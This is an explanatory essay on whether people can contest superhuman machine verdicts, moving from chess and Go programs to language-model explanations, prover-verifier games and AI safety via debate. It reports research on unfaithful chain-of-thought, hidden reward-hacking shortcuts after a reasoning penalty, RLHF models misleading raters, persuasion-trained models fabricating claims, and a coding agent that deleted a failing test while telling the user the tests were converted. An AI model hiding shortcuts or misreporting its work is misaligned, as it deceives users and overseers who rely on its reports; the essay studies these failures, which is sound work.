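With only a few pieces left on the board, computers can do the whole calculation. An *endgame tablebase* is a file that lists every possible position with up to a certain number of pieces, counting the kings, together with its exact result under perfect play. Programs build it backwards from checkmate. If *d*(*p*) is the number of single moves, by either side, from position *p* to checkmate, then

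$$d(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the player to move is checkmated} \\ 1 + \min d(q) & \text{if some move leads to a position } q \text{ that is lost for the opponent} \\ 1 + \max d(q) & \text{if every move leads to a position } q \text{ that is won for the opponent} \end{cases}$$

The minimum covers only the opponent's lost positions, because a winning player takes the fastest route to mate. The last rule uses a maximum because the loser holds out for as long as possible. When the rules give no more wins or losses, every remaining position is a draw.

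Anyone can check an entry in the table against the entries one move away. If a position is marked as lost but one of its moves leads to a draw, the table is wrong. The whole table is right if every entry passes this check. There are about 424 trillion positions with up to seven pieces, so a person checking one a second would need over 13 million years. In practice, a computer does it.

The longest wins in these tables are far longer than expected. In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a six-piece ending, with king, rook and knight against king and two knights, in which White needs 243 moves to force a capture that leaves a simpler win. Tables computed at Moscow State University in 2012 extended the search to seven pieces, where the longest forced checkmate takes 549 moves. In 2022, without complete eight-piece tables, Marc Bourzutschky reported an eight-piece position in which the winning side needs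 584 moves just to reach a simpler winning ending.

Strong players can't make sense of the longest of these sequences. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through Stiller's ending and found it eerie. He wrote that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned the game yesterday, and compared them to being told the meaning of life in Estonian. For hundreds of moves the pieces seem to wander, with no intermediate goal that a player could aim for.

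Even an expert can fail to carry out a short tablebase win. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook, an ending that books treated as a routine win. Ken Thompson's computer defended using a tablebase. It made moves that no human defender would choose, and Browne failed to win within the 50 moves allowed. After studying the ending, he tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

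Tables have also overturned settled human opinion. From the mid-nineteenth century, players believed that a knight could draw against two bishops from a certain defensive position. In 1983 Thompson's table showed that the bishops win, though it can take 66 moves. People had given an intelligible reason for calling the ending a draw, and the table showed that they were wrong but contained no comparable reason why the bishops win.

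Many endings are much less mysterious. In the 1990s the English grandmaster John Nunn used five-piece tables to write three books, and found principles in the tables that players could use. The longest wins may also contain plans that nobody has found, but the table's verdict doesn't depend on anyone finding them.

People still have one substantial objection to a tablebase win, which is that the table may have solved a slightly different game. Under tournament rules, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Some tables ignore this rule, and most of the spectacular wins would be draws in a real game. These tables are correct about the game without the rule, so the mistake is of the same kind as proving a formal statement that differs from the theorem people meant.

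### Which of these verdicts people can contest

A short tactical refutation gives people a reason they can fully contest. The beginner in the opening trap understands that the rook is lost, can test every legal escape, and would change the verdict on the line by finding one that worked. The engine is thousands of times faster, but the beginner can still check its verdict because the relevant part of its search fits on a few lines of paper.

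A 549-move checkmate is more like the original Riemann proof. Every step is explicit, the result is exact, and a single inconsistent entry in the table would discredit it. But it contains no idea that a person could grasp and argue with. A user can rely on the table to find out whether the position is won, though they would learn almost nothing from it about how to win.

Move 37 has neither of these advantages. No line of play from P10 ends in a captured group or any other result that would settle the argument, and nobody can compute the rest of the game exactly. People can propose replies, and stronger programs can give second opinions, but each leads to another judgement of a whole position. People can contest the reasons commentators have found for the move, but AlphaGo's verdict may not have been based on them.

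Wu's description of modern Go programs makes this more uncomfortable, because it implies that the programs are furthest ahead of people on the verdicts that lines of play do least to justify. He says their weakest point is exact calculation in sharp positions, where professionals still occasionally see further than the best programs. Nobody outplays them by slowly accumulating small advantages through better judgement. Even the top professional Shin Jinseo received a two-stone handicap when he beat KataGo two games to one in 2026, in a match that Lantz discusses in *Go Lives*.

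## Whether people can be taught a machine's reasons

Studying a machine might eventually let people dispute verdicts that nobody can dispute today, much as mathematicians are now working through the Riemann proof. Board games offer the best evidence on whether this happens, because strong players have spent years studying superhuman programs and the players' own games show what they learned.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

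In the most direct attempt to teach people a machine's reasons, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for chess ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Their *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes the experiment, and *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) gives the full scores.

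When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each unit in its network produces a number called an activation. Schut and colleagues took the line of play that AlphaZero rated best in a position and compared it with a worse line from the same search. They then looked for a list of weights, *v*, that gives the better line at least as high a total at every step:

$$\text{minimise } \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \text{ for every step } t$$

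*z*ₜ⁺ is the list of activations after *t* moves of the better line, and *z*ₜ⁻ is the same for the worse line. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching activation and adding up the results. ‖*v*‖₁ is the total size of the weights, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero. (A list made up entirely of zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so a working version has to demand some minimum difference.)

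Suppose a network had only two units, which produce 3 and 5 in the better line and 1 and 5 in the worse one. The weights (1, 0) separate the two lines, giving totals of 3 and 1. The second unit, which produces the same value in both lines, has a weight of 0. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 units.

The researchers call each list of weights a *concept*. Many concepts were already known to every player or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in several ways. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, enough to score about 61% against the weaker one, so these concepts were probably ones that AlphaZero had learned late in its training.

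Next they tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The early version learned faster from positions that shared a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

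The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept's weights from activations in AlphaZero's games and from activations in games between grandmasters. They kept only the concepts they could rebuild more accurately from AlphaZero's games, which removed another 27.1%. Passing this filter shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play, but not that it is new to grandmasters, who might know the idea and avoid it because they think it is bad.

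Each grandmaster then spent two hours on puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They spent another hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's answers and the lines from its search, then two hours on new puzzles that used the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or an explanation for any concept. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
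|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 version gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. Either way, the group went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving nearly half.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster playing White developed a bishop to the square e3, as most strong players would. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where Black can attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's move matters a few moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible trade. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better after the trade because the pawn on h6 has exposed Black's king, and White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

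This is a much better reason than anyone has found for move 37. A player can put the pawn back and see whether the queen sacrifice still works, or check whether Black can leave the pawn alone. But the line still ends in an evaluation, so a player who doubts that White is better will have to ask for further reasons.

The reason also explains only this move. Schut and colleagues wrote their own description of the concept behind it, but concede that it may not be clear what this puzzle has in common with another for the same concept. The grandmaster who studied that concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

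### What the grandmasters' scores measured

The study had only four participants and no control group. The new puzzles may have been easier, although Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If studying had no effect and scores were equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18.

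The grandmasters may also have simply learned that the test's answers tended to be strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think it is less of a problem with players who look for unusual moves all the time, and they describe the result as a proof of concept. A group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games could have settled this. The experimenters made that comparison when teaching the early version of AlphaZero, but not when teaching people.

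A more basic problem is that the study counted an answer as correct only if it was AlphaZero's own move, backed by sound reasoning. Schut and colleagues did not remove puzzles in which another move was nearly as good. One grandmaster called a pawn move by AlphaZero "definitely a wrong move". A player who acted on such an objection in the test would have scored nothing, even if the objection was right. The study therefore measured whether grandmasters came to agree with AlphaZero, and it can't show whether they became better at catching its mistakes.

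A person can have one of these abilities without the other. Suppose a program recommends a move in each of 100 positions and is wrong in 10 of them. A player chooses a move in every position without seeing the recommendation, and each choice that differs from the program's counts as an objection. The figures below are invented.

| | Agrees when program is right (of 90) | Agrees when program is wrong (of 10) | Total agreement | Errors caught | Objections that are justified |
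|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before study | 54 | 3 | 57 | 7 | 7 of 43 (16%) |
| After learning to imitate | 72 | 7 | 79 | 3 | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| After learning to judge | 72 | 2 | 74 | 8 | 8 of 26 (31%) |

If researchers scored players only on how often they agreed with the program, a player who had learned to imitate it would score higher than one who had learned to judge its moves. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to include positions where the program's move is known to be bad, perhaps because an endgame tablebase refutes it, and test whether players are more likely to reject it after studying.

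### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Go provides far more data, because professionals changed how they trained when strong programs appeared. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. They scored every move with Leela Zero, an open-source program that was itself far stronger than any human:

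$$\text{gap} = V(\text{after Leela Zero's move}) - V(\text{after the player's move})$$

*V* is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If Leela Zero's move would leave the player with a 55% chance and the player's own move leaves 52%, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap was about 3.5 points.

AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 gave professionals new moves to study, but they could only guess at the reasoning behind them. Their play hardly improved over the next year and a half. In October 2017 Leela Zero became available, and players could run it themselves to see several candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the predicted continuation. Professionals' play then clearly improved, but only in each player's first 50 moves. Later in the game, they played no better than before AlphaGo.

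Military service provided a comparison group. South Korean men have to serve for 18 to 24 months, and professional players in the army had little access to Go programs and could play in a tournament at most once a month. Their gap stayed roughly flat after Leela Zero's release, while the gap for players with access fell.

This makes it less likely that some general change in Go caused the improvement. But conscripts also missed ordinary practice and conversation with other professionals, who were learning from the programs. They played so few games that a modest improvement would have been hard to detect.

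Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from an AI's reasoning processes and not from its actions alone. But the players saw evaluations and lines of play, which are only sometimes reasons that a person can contest. The measure of learning is a problem here too, because players could learn from Leela Zero and it was also used to score their play. A player who had picked up one of its mistakes would have scored better for repeating it.

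A larger study partly answers this worry by using a different program, KataGo, to evaluate moves. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) scored 5.8 million professional Go moves going back to 1950. The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

They also tested whether players had just memorised the machine's moves. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these moves also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, even though 99% of opening sequences were historically new by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommendation, which would have taken the game out of any memorised sequence. Professionals had evidently learned something they could apply to positions they had never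 seen. However, KataGo might share some of Leela Zero's errors, and the study didn't test whether professionals had become better at spotting KataGo's errors.

### Reasons or mass feedback

The essayist Henrik Karlsson doubts that players improved because they could follow the program's reasoning. On Go forums, he noticed that people who used Lizzie, a tool for displaying Leela Zero's analysis, mostly looked for the moves where their estimated chance of winning suddenly dropped. He suggests that professionals improved by flooding themselves with examples of how the program plays. Their old explanations may even have held them back, since human players favour rules simple enough to state and programs have no need of such rules. (Karlsson also writes that 40% of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorised, but in the 2023 study 40% is the share of all moves that matched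 KataGo's choice.)

A strong amateur who replied to Karlsson thought that top players instead use the programs to try out replies, like the beginner in the opening trap. They may find that an obvious counter fails because of one nearby stone, and then they know what to look for in other positions. The amateur added that seeing many such lines could also train a player's intuition, so both explanations might be right.

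The Korean data can't separate the effect of the estimated chances of winning from the effect of the full lines, because Leela Zero gave players both at once, along with unlimited practice games. An experiment could do so by giving some players only the estimates and others the lines as well. If both groups improved equally, Karlsson would probably be right.

The answer affects whether people can contest a recommendation. A player who has found the crucial stone has a reason that others can examine, and can object if the program recommends the same move when the stone is absent. A player trained by mass feedback may sense that a recommendation is wrong without being able to say why. That feeling can still be a useful prompt to investigate, but it doesn't give other people a reason they can test.

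### How professionals train now

Professionals' accounts fit Karlsson's explanation better than the hopeful one. In February 2026 Michelle Kim of MIT Technology Review reported, in *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think*, that players train to copy AI moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand them. One top professional, quoted in the forum thread where Blass discussed the article, says that learning from AI is less about thinking through each move rationally than about developing "a gut feeling". In the same thread Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor at Myongji University, says that the best players have not yet deduced the general principles behind the programs' moves. Lee Sedol, now retired, compares the new style of study to copying from an answer key.

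Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, matches the AI's choice on more than 37% of moves, according to dig.watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. The average for professionals is 28.5%, according to the newsletter Live in the Future. Shin plays a different move from the AI's choice about six times in ten, but he may not be objecting to its choice in most of those cases, because several moves are often about equally good and he can't see during a game which one the program ranks first.

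He also does more than copy KataGo's moves. Every morning he opens the program, finds the blue spot that marks its top move, and rearranges the stones to work out why the move is there. He calls this "almost like an ascetic practice".

The programs have made it easier to challenge human experts. Women had less access than men to elite training groups, and many now use AI to study games by top male players. One player told Kim that these men had once seemed infallible, but "now, I know that they make mistakes". She can contest a champion's move by showing the engine's reply, but she has no similar authority to consult when she doubts the engine.

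### Who can object, and after how much study

*How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 749,190 moves by professional players with an AI program's solutions. After the program's release, players made fewer and smaller errors and chose its moves more often, especially early in the game. Younger and less skilled professionals seem to have improved the most.

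But the players whose agreement with the program increases most may not become the best at objecting to it. The amateur who answered Karlsson said that questioning a program helps only a player strong enough to judge its answers. A weaker player can copy an excellent opening move on the first day, but needs much more skill to find a plausible counter and recognise whether the program has really dealt with it.

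Even the strongest Go players remain far behind KataGo. Shin Jinseo had studied it every day for years before he won their handicap match in July 2026. 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that an unexpected move in the opening still led him to a heavy defeat in the first game. If he and KataGo disagree about a quiet position, KataGo is still much more likely to be right.

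Some of what the programs have learned may also be hard to put into human terms. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for familiar ideas, such as control of the centre, inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect these ideas with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers that do more to determine its play. An explanation built from familiar ideas might therefore leave out much of why the network chose a move. Schut and colleagues avoided the need for words by teaching with examples, but a grandmaster who learns a pattern this way may be unable to explain it to anyone else.

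Studying a machine's reasons also takes a lot of time. The chess experiment took about 20 hours of world champions' time and covered 13 concepts. Go professionals trained with programs for more than two years, and by March 2020 they had improved only in the first 50 of the roughly 108 moves each plays in a typical game. People may have to redo some of this work when a new version of a program appears, because Schut and colleagues drew their concepts from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed.

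Schut and colleagues suggest an easy improvement to the lessons, letting grandmasters play their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. That would bring the lessons closer to what the strong amateur describes. It would also let players practice objecting, and researchers could count how often the players' objections held up.

Games are unusually well suited to learning. A Go player can question a program thousands of times a month and get an answer within seconds, and every game has a clear result. To question a system's advice about bridges, a city would need an engineer who had studied the system's verdicts on many bridges whose true condition later became known. There may be few such cases, and it can take years to find out whether a bridge was safe. If the city found such an engineer, she might be able to dispute the system's reasons, but the mayor and the residents would still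 have to trust her judgement.

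## When the reasons a machine states are not the ones it acted on

A chess engine doesn't explain its moves, so people have to work out the reasons themselves. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, will explain any verdict in prose that an ordinary reader can follow and argue with, but the reasons they give may not be the ones the verdict rests on.

Suppose a city asks a model which of four firms should repair its bridge. The model recommends Northgate and explains that Northgate has the most experience with steel piers. In fact, the model picks whichever bid comes first in the file. A rival might prove that it has more experience, but next time the model will still recommend the first bid and give a different reason. If Northgate does have the most experience, the rival's challenge will fail, even though the city still has no evidence that the model is good at choosing firms.

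The model in this example invents its reason after reaching its verdict. A model can also give a true reason but leave out the decisive one. Northgate's experience may have counted a little, but the model had already ruled out the other three firms because their bids ran to more than ten pages. The city could investigate Northgate's experience for months without learning about the page limit. A model may also give a reason because it persuades people. If past councils approved every recommendation that promised local jobs, the recommendations of a model trained on their approval may promise local jobs regardless of why it chose the firm.

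### Experiments on written reasoning

Most of the evidence is about *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A), then asked a new question. The models tended to choose (A) and wrote detailed justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

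That year, Lanham and colleagues removed a model's reasoning, reworded it, inserted mistakes or replaced it with meaningless filler, as *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes. If inserting a mistake doesn't change the answer, the reasoning probably didn't determine it.

Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to work at length before answering. These are more faithful than other models, but far from reliable. In 2025 Chen and colleagues slipped hints into questions and checked whether models that used the hints acknowledged them. The models often did so less than 20% of the time, a result that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites. Models also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model might answer "Yes" both to whether X is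 greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X. Someone who saw only one of those answers could find the argument for it sensible.

Hints are a harsh test, though, because a model can copy a hint without reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, but also that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, predictions of a reasoning model's behaviour made from its transcript alone scored 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one small model, tools that inspect the network's internals didn't improve the predictions. So written reasoning is informative, and it may be the best evidence available for hard questions.

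A reader can object to a stated step that the model's answer didn't depend on. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes models that make an error in a written step of a maths problem, correct it without saying so, and reach the right answer. A reader who spots the error is right about the step, but hasn't found a fault in the reasoning that produced the answer.

Models also differ in what their stated reasoning leaves out. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested three models on tasks that required faithfulness to a source document. On a set of opposing sources, 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's written reasoning argued that the source was misinformation, and the output then departed from it. GPT-4o's main failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning the departure. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 81.3% of its reasoning classed as faithful. The paper describes Claude's pattern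 as the more dangerous because it looks responsible. But a reader who also has the original instruction can dispute Claude's claim that the source is misinformation, whereas GPT-4o's reasoning gives no reason for the departure that a reader could dispute.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link, across models and datasets, between unfaithful explanations and wrong answers. It did find that the more unfaithful an answer was to the written steps, the higher the model's uncertainty tended to be, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. This was particularly true of answers that depended on steps other than the ones meant to support them. An unfaithful explanation therefore justifies rechecking a verdict but is a poor reason to reverse it.

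*Position* (2026), a paper on making models self-consistent, describes a more direct test: changing the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning. The city could edit Northgate's bid to replace its steel experience with experience building concrete piers. If the model still recommends Northgate, experience with steel wasn't decisive. (It may still have counted, since a verdict can have two reasons that are each sufficient.) The test won't reveal the page limit, because it isn't in the stated reasoning. Researchers can also train models to pass tests like this one, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that such training improves one measure of faithfulness and may not carry over to others.

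### Google's accidental penalty

Pressuring a model to write better-looking reasons can make those reasons less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (scoring well without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

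Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from Google's safety report. Over the same run, features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. Suppose that the run began with 100 shortcuts and that their number also grew by 26%:

| | Shortcuts | Mentioned in the reasoning | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 100 | 89 | 11 |
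| End of training | 126 | 80 | 46 |

The 61% figure is based on words about shortcuts, which is why it is so much larger than the fall from 89 to 80. A supervisor who tracked those words would have seen a large improvement while the number of unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled.

This was one small run that did not produce any released model. But in a similar run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so penalising the reasoning probably caused the drop. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

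An AI's reasoning can also reveal what its explanation to the user leaves out. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with AI programming agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one session, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but told the user in its summary, with a green tick, that the tests had been converted. Someone who read both could object immediately, but the summary alone gives no sign of a problem.

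People may soon have less of a model's reasoning to read. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of steps.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

An explanation could still be useful if it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that explanations may make this harder. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually by using a second model to predict their ratings.

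Wen and colleagues recruited 35 people to judge answers about long passages and 10 students to judge computer programs. Each reader saw a model's answer and its argument for that answer, and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was correct. Each student had ten minutes per program and could run tests. After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' accuracy barely improved. In one of the two question-answering experiments, readers approved 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before RLHF. The readers reported that the trained model picked out or made up supporting evidence.

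These numbers are now much weaker evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the original study's code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the three experiments and found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

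Other studies support that weaker claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF made models more likely to make positive claims, especially when they had no information about whether the claims were true. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how raters who reward agreement can teach a model to agree with false premises. This also makes it less useful to contest a model's reasons, because a model that gives in to every objection will concede whether or not the objection is right.

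*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded small models only for changing a listener's belief. Against a stubborn listener, one model fabricated about one claim per game at the start and more than six after 100 steps of training. No developer would openly train an assistant this way, so the experiment shows that rewarding persuasion alone can increase fabrication, but not how much ordinary training does.

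Models can already persuade people of falsehoods. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared models with people paid to persuade. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than the people when arguing for true answers and DeepSeek v3 was not, but the models' advantage was more consistent when they argued for false answers. The same skill can evidently produce explanations that move people towards the truth or away from it.

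In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the human and AI persuaders could have relied on misleading but technically true statements alone, but they did so in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. This is encouraging, because it means a deceptive argument usually contained a false statement that someone with the time and means could have caught.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

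OpenAI tried to train models to give explanations that expose mistakes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used school maths problems with known answers. A *prover* writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the *verifier*, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the process repeats.

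Ideally, the verifier's score *v* would have two properties:

$$\text{the helpful prover's solution } z \text{ is correct} \Rightarrow v(x, z) = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{any solution } z' \text{ is wrong} \Rightarrow v(x, z') = 0$$

*x* denotes the problem. The second property matters most for contestability because it means that the verifier accepts no wrong solution, however well written. Real verifiers only approximate this property.

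Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the prover only for correct answers made its solutions largely unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. After several rounds of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. They also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, though this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. So training a model to explain itself clearly also produced one that was better at deceiving people, which developers would have to keep out of use.

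Training a model to write clear solutions makes it less accurate, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that in the original experiment such a model got 60% correct, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness. They repeated the comparison with smaller models and found a larger gap. They then tried having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form the verifier can check.

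| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Trained to be correct and checkable at once | 22.3% |
| Trained for correctness, then translated | 56.9% |

The translator almost eliminates the tax, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found its solutions easier to check. Part of the gap may also exist because their ordinary prover couldn't reason before writing its solution.

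Both methods face two difficulties with superhuman verdicts. They need training problems with known answers, which the hardest questions don't have, and they may fail when the verifier is much weaker than the prover. The OpenAI game worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. Kirchner and colleagues say better settings might fix this, but they also suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work. People may likewise be unable to check the work of some superhuman systems.

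### People also explain themselves afterwards

One objection is that people also give reasons they didn't act on. In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) examines this effect, called choice blindness, in feedback from people and AI systems.

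The objection is right that sincere human explanations are often false. It doesn't make an unfaithful machine explanation any more useful, and the stated reason matters more for a superhuman verdict, because there may be no second expert to consult. An engineer who has cited Northgate's experience in public will also find it awkward to ignore experience in the next contest. A model feels no such pressure, and its next explanation will be consistent with this one only if its training made it so. (Whether it is fair to demand more of machines than of people is a separate question.)

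### When faithfulness does not matter

Kirchner and colleagues point out that people can check whether a legible solution is correct while "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". Kim and Lee call their translator faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which it does 99.8% of the time, but its argument need not resemble the solver's at all. By the standard used for the bridge, such an argument is a reason invented after the verdict, though for a maths problem this is harmless if the argument is valid.

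A valid proof supports its theorem no matter how anyone arrived at the theorem, even if a mathematician first guessed it in a dream. People accept the theorem because of the proof, so a hole in the proof would remove their grounds for believing the theorem. The proof can therefore be a reason that people can contest, even if the machine reached its conclusion some other way. But it must be the proof that somebody checked, which is why the mismatch between OpenAI's written and formal Navier–Stokes proofs matters.

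Faithfulness stops mattering only when the stated reason is enough to establish the verdict and people can check all of it. Some practical advice meets this condition for one verdict but not for the opposite one. If a system recommends closing a bridge because a pier has cracked right through, an engineer who confirms the crack has enough reason to close the bridge, even if the system acted on something else. But if the system recommends keeping the bridge open because the piers are sound, confirming this doesn't show that the bridge is safe, because the danger could be in the foundations or the cables.

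The recommendation of Northgate can't meet the condition. Choosing the best of four firms means weighing experience against price, safety and much else, and no single fact about Northgate settles the choice. The city has to know which factors the model gave weight to and which it ignored.

Even a perfect proof shows only that its theorem is true. Someone deciding whether to rely on the system's next verdict, which may come without a proof, still needs to know how the system reached this one. Similarly, the programming agent's users could have confirmed that all the remaining tests passed, but they would also have wanted to know that the agent deletes tests it can't fix.

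## Cross-examination by a rival machine

An engineer can confirm every reason a system gives for keeping a bridge open and still miss a danger that the system left out. A second system, equally capable and rewarded for proving the first one wrong, might direct her to the foundations. She could then settle the dispute by inspecting them, even though both systems can assess a bridge without her help.

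In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned this idea into a way of training AI systems. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each attacks the other's last point, without listing everything relevant to the choice, until one has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The method depends on the claim that lying in such a contest is harder than refuting a lie.

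### From certificates to debates

The theory compares which questions a judge with limited time can settle with different kinds of help. It treats the judge as a program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. The questions such a judge can answer alone form the class P.

Given a certificate, such as the factors of a large number, the judge can verify claims in the class NP. But a claim such as "White wins whatever Black does" may have no short certificate, because the evidence has to cover every reply Black could make.

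Questioning the source of the answer can achieve more. Suppose a colour-blind judge holds two balls that look identical to him, and somebody claims that they are different colours. The judge hides the balls, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who is bluffing has to guess, and will be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. Twenty correct answers can therefore convince the judge that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

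Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a limited judge can question a single all-powerful machine to check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, a class of problems defined by how much memory they need. Theorists write this result as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorem needs a problem with an exact mathematical definition. It does not apply when the answer depends on something the judge can consult but not write down as a formula, such as people's opinion of whether a contract clause is clear. Two competing machines can get around this difficulty, so a second machine can still be useful despite the theorem.

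In a debate with one statement from each side, Alice wins if she can make a statement *x* such that the judge *H* still agrees with her after every possible reply *y*. Longer debates add more turns:

$$\exists x_0\; \forall x_1\; \exists x_2 \cdots \quad H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

Here *q* is the question, ∃ means "there is a statement by Alice", and ∀ means "for every reply by Bob". Irving and colleagues show that a limited judge can settle every problem in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly and the number of turns can grow with the size of the question. These problems include deciding who can force a win in Go or chess on boards of any size, if the rules limit the length of the game.

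### Playing out one branch

A tiny game shows how the judge can do this by looking at a single position. White moves, Black replies, White moves again, and the game ends. Each player has two options at every turn, so there are eight final positions.

| White's first move | Black's reply | If White then goes left | If White then goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | White wins | Black wins |
| A | D | Black wins | Black wins |
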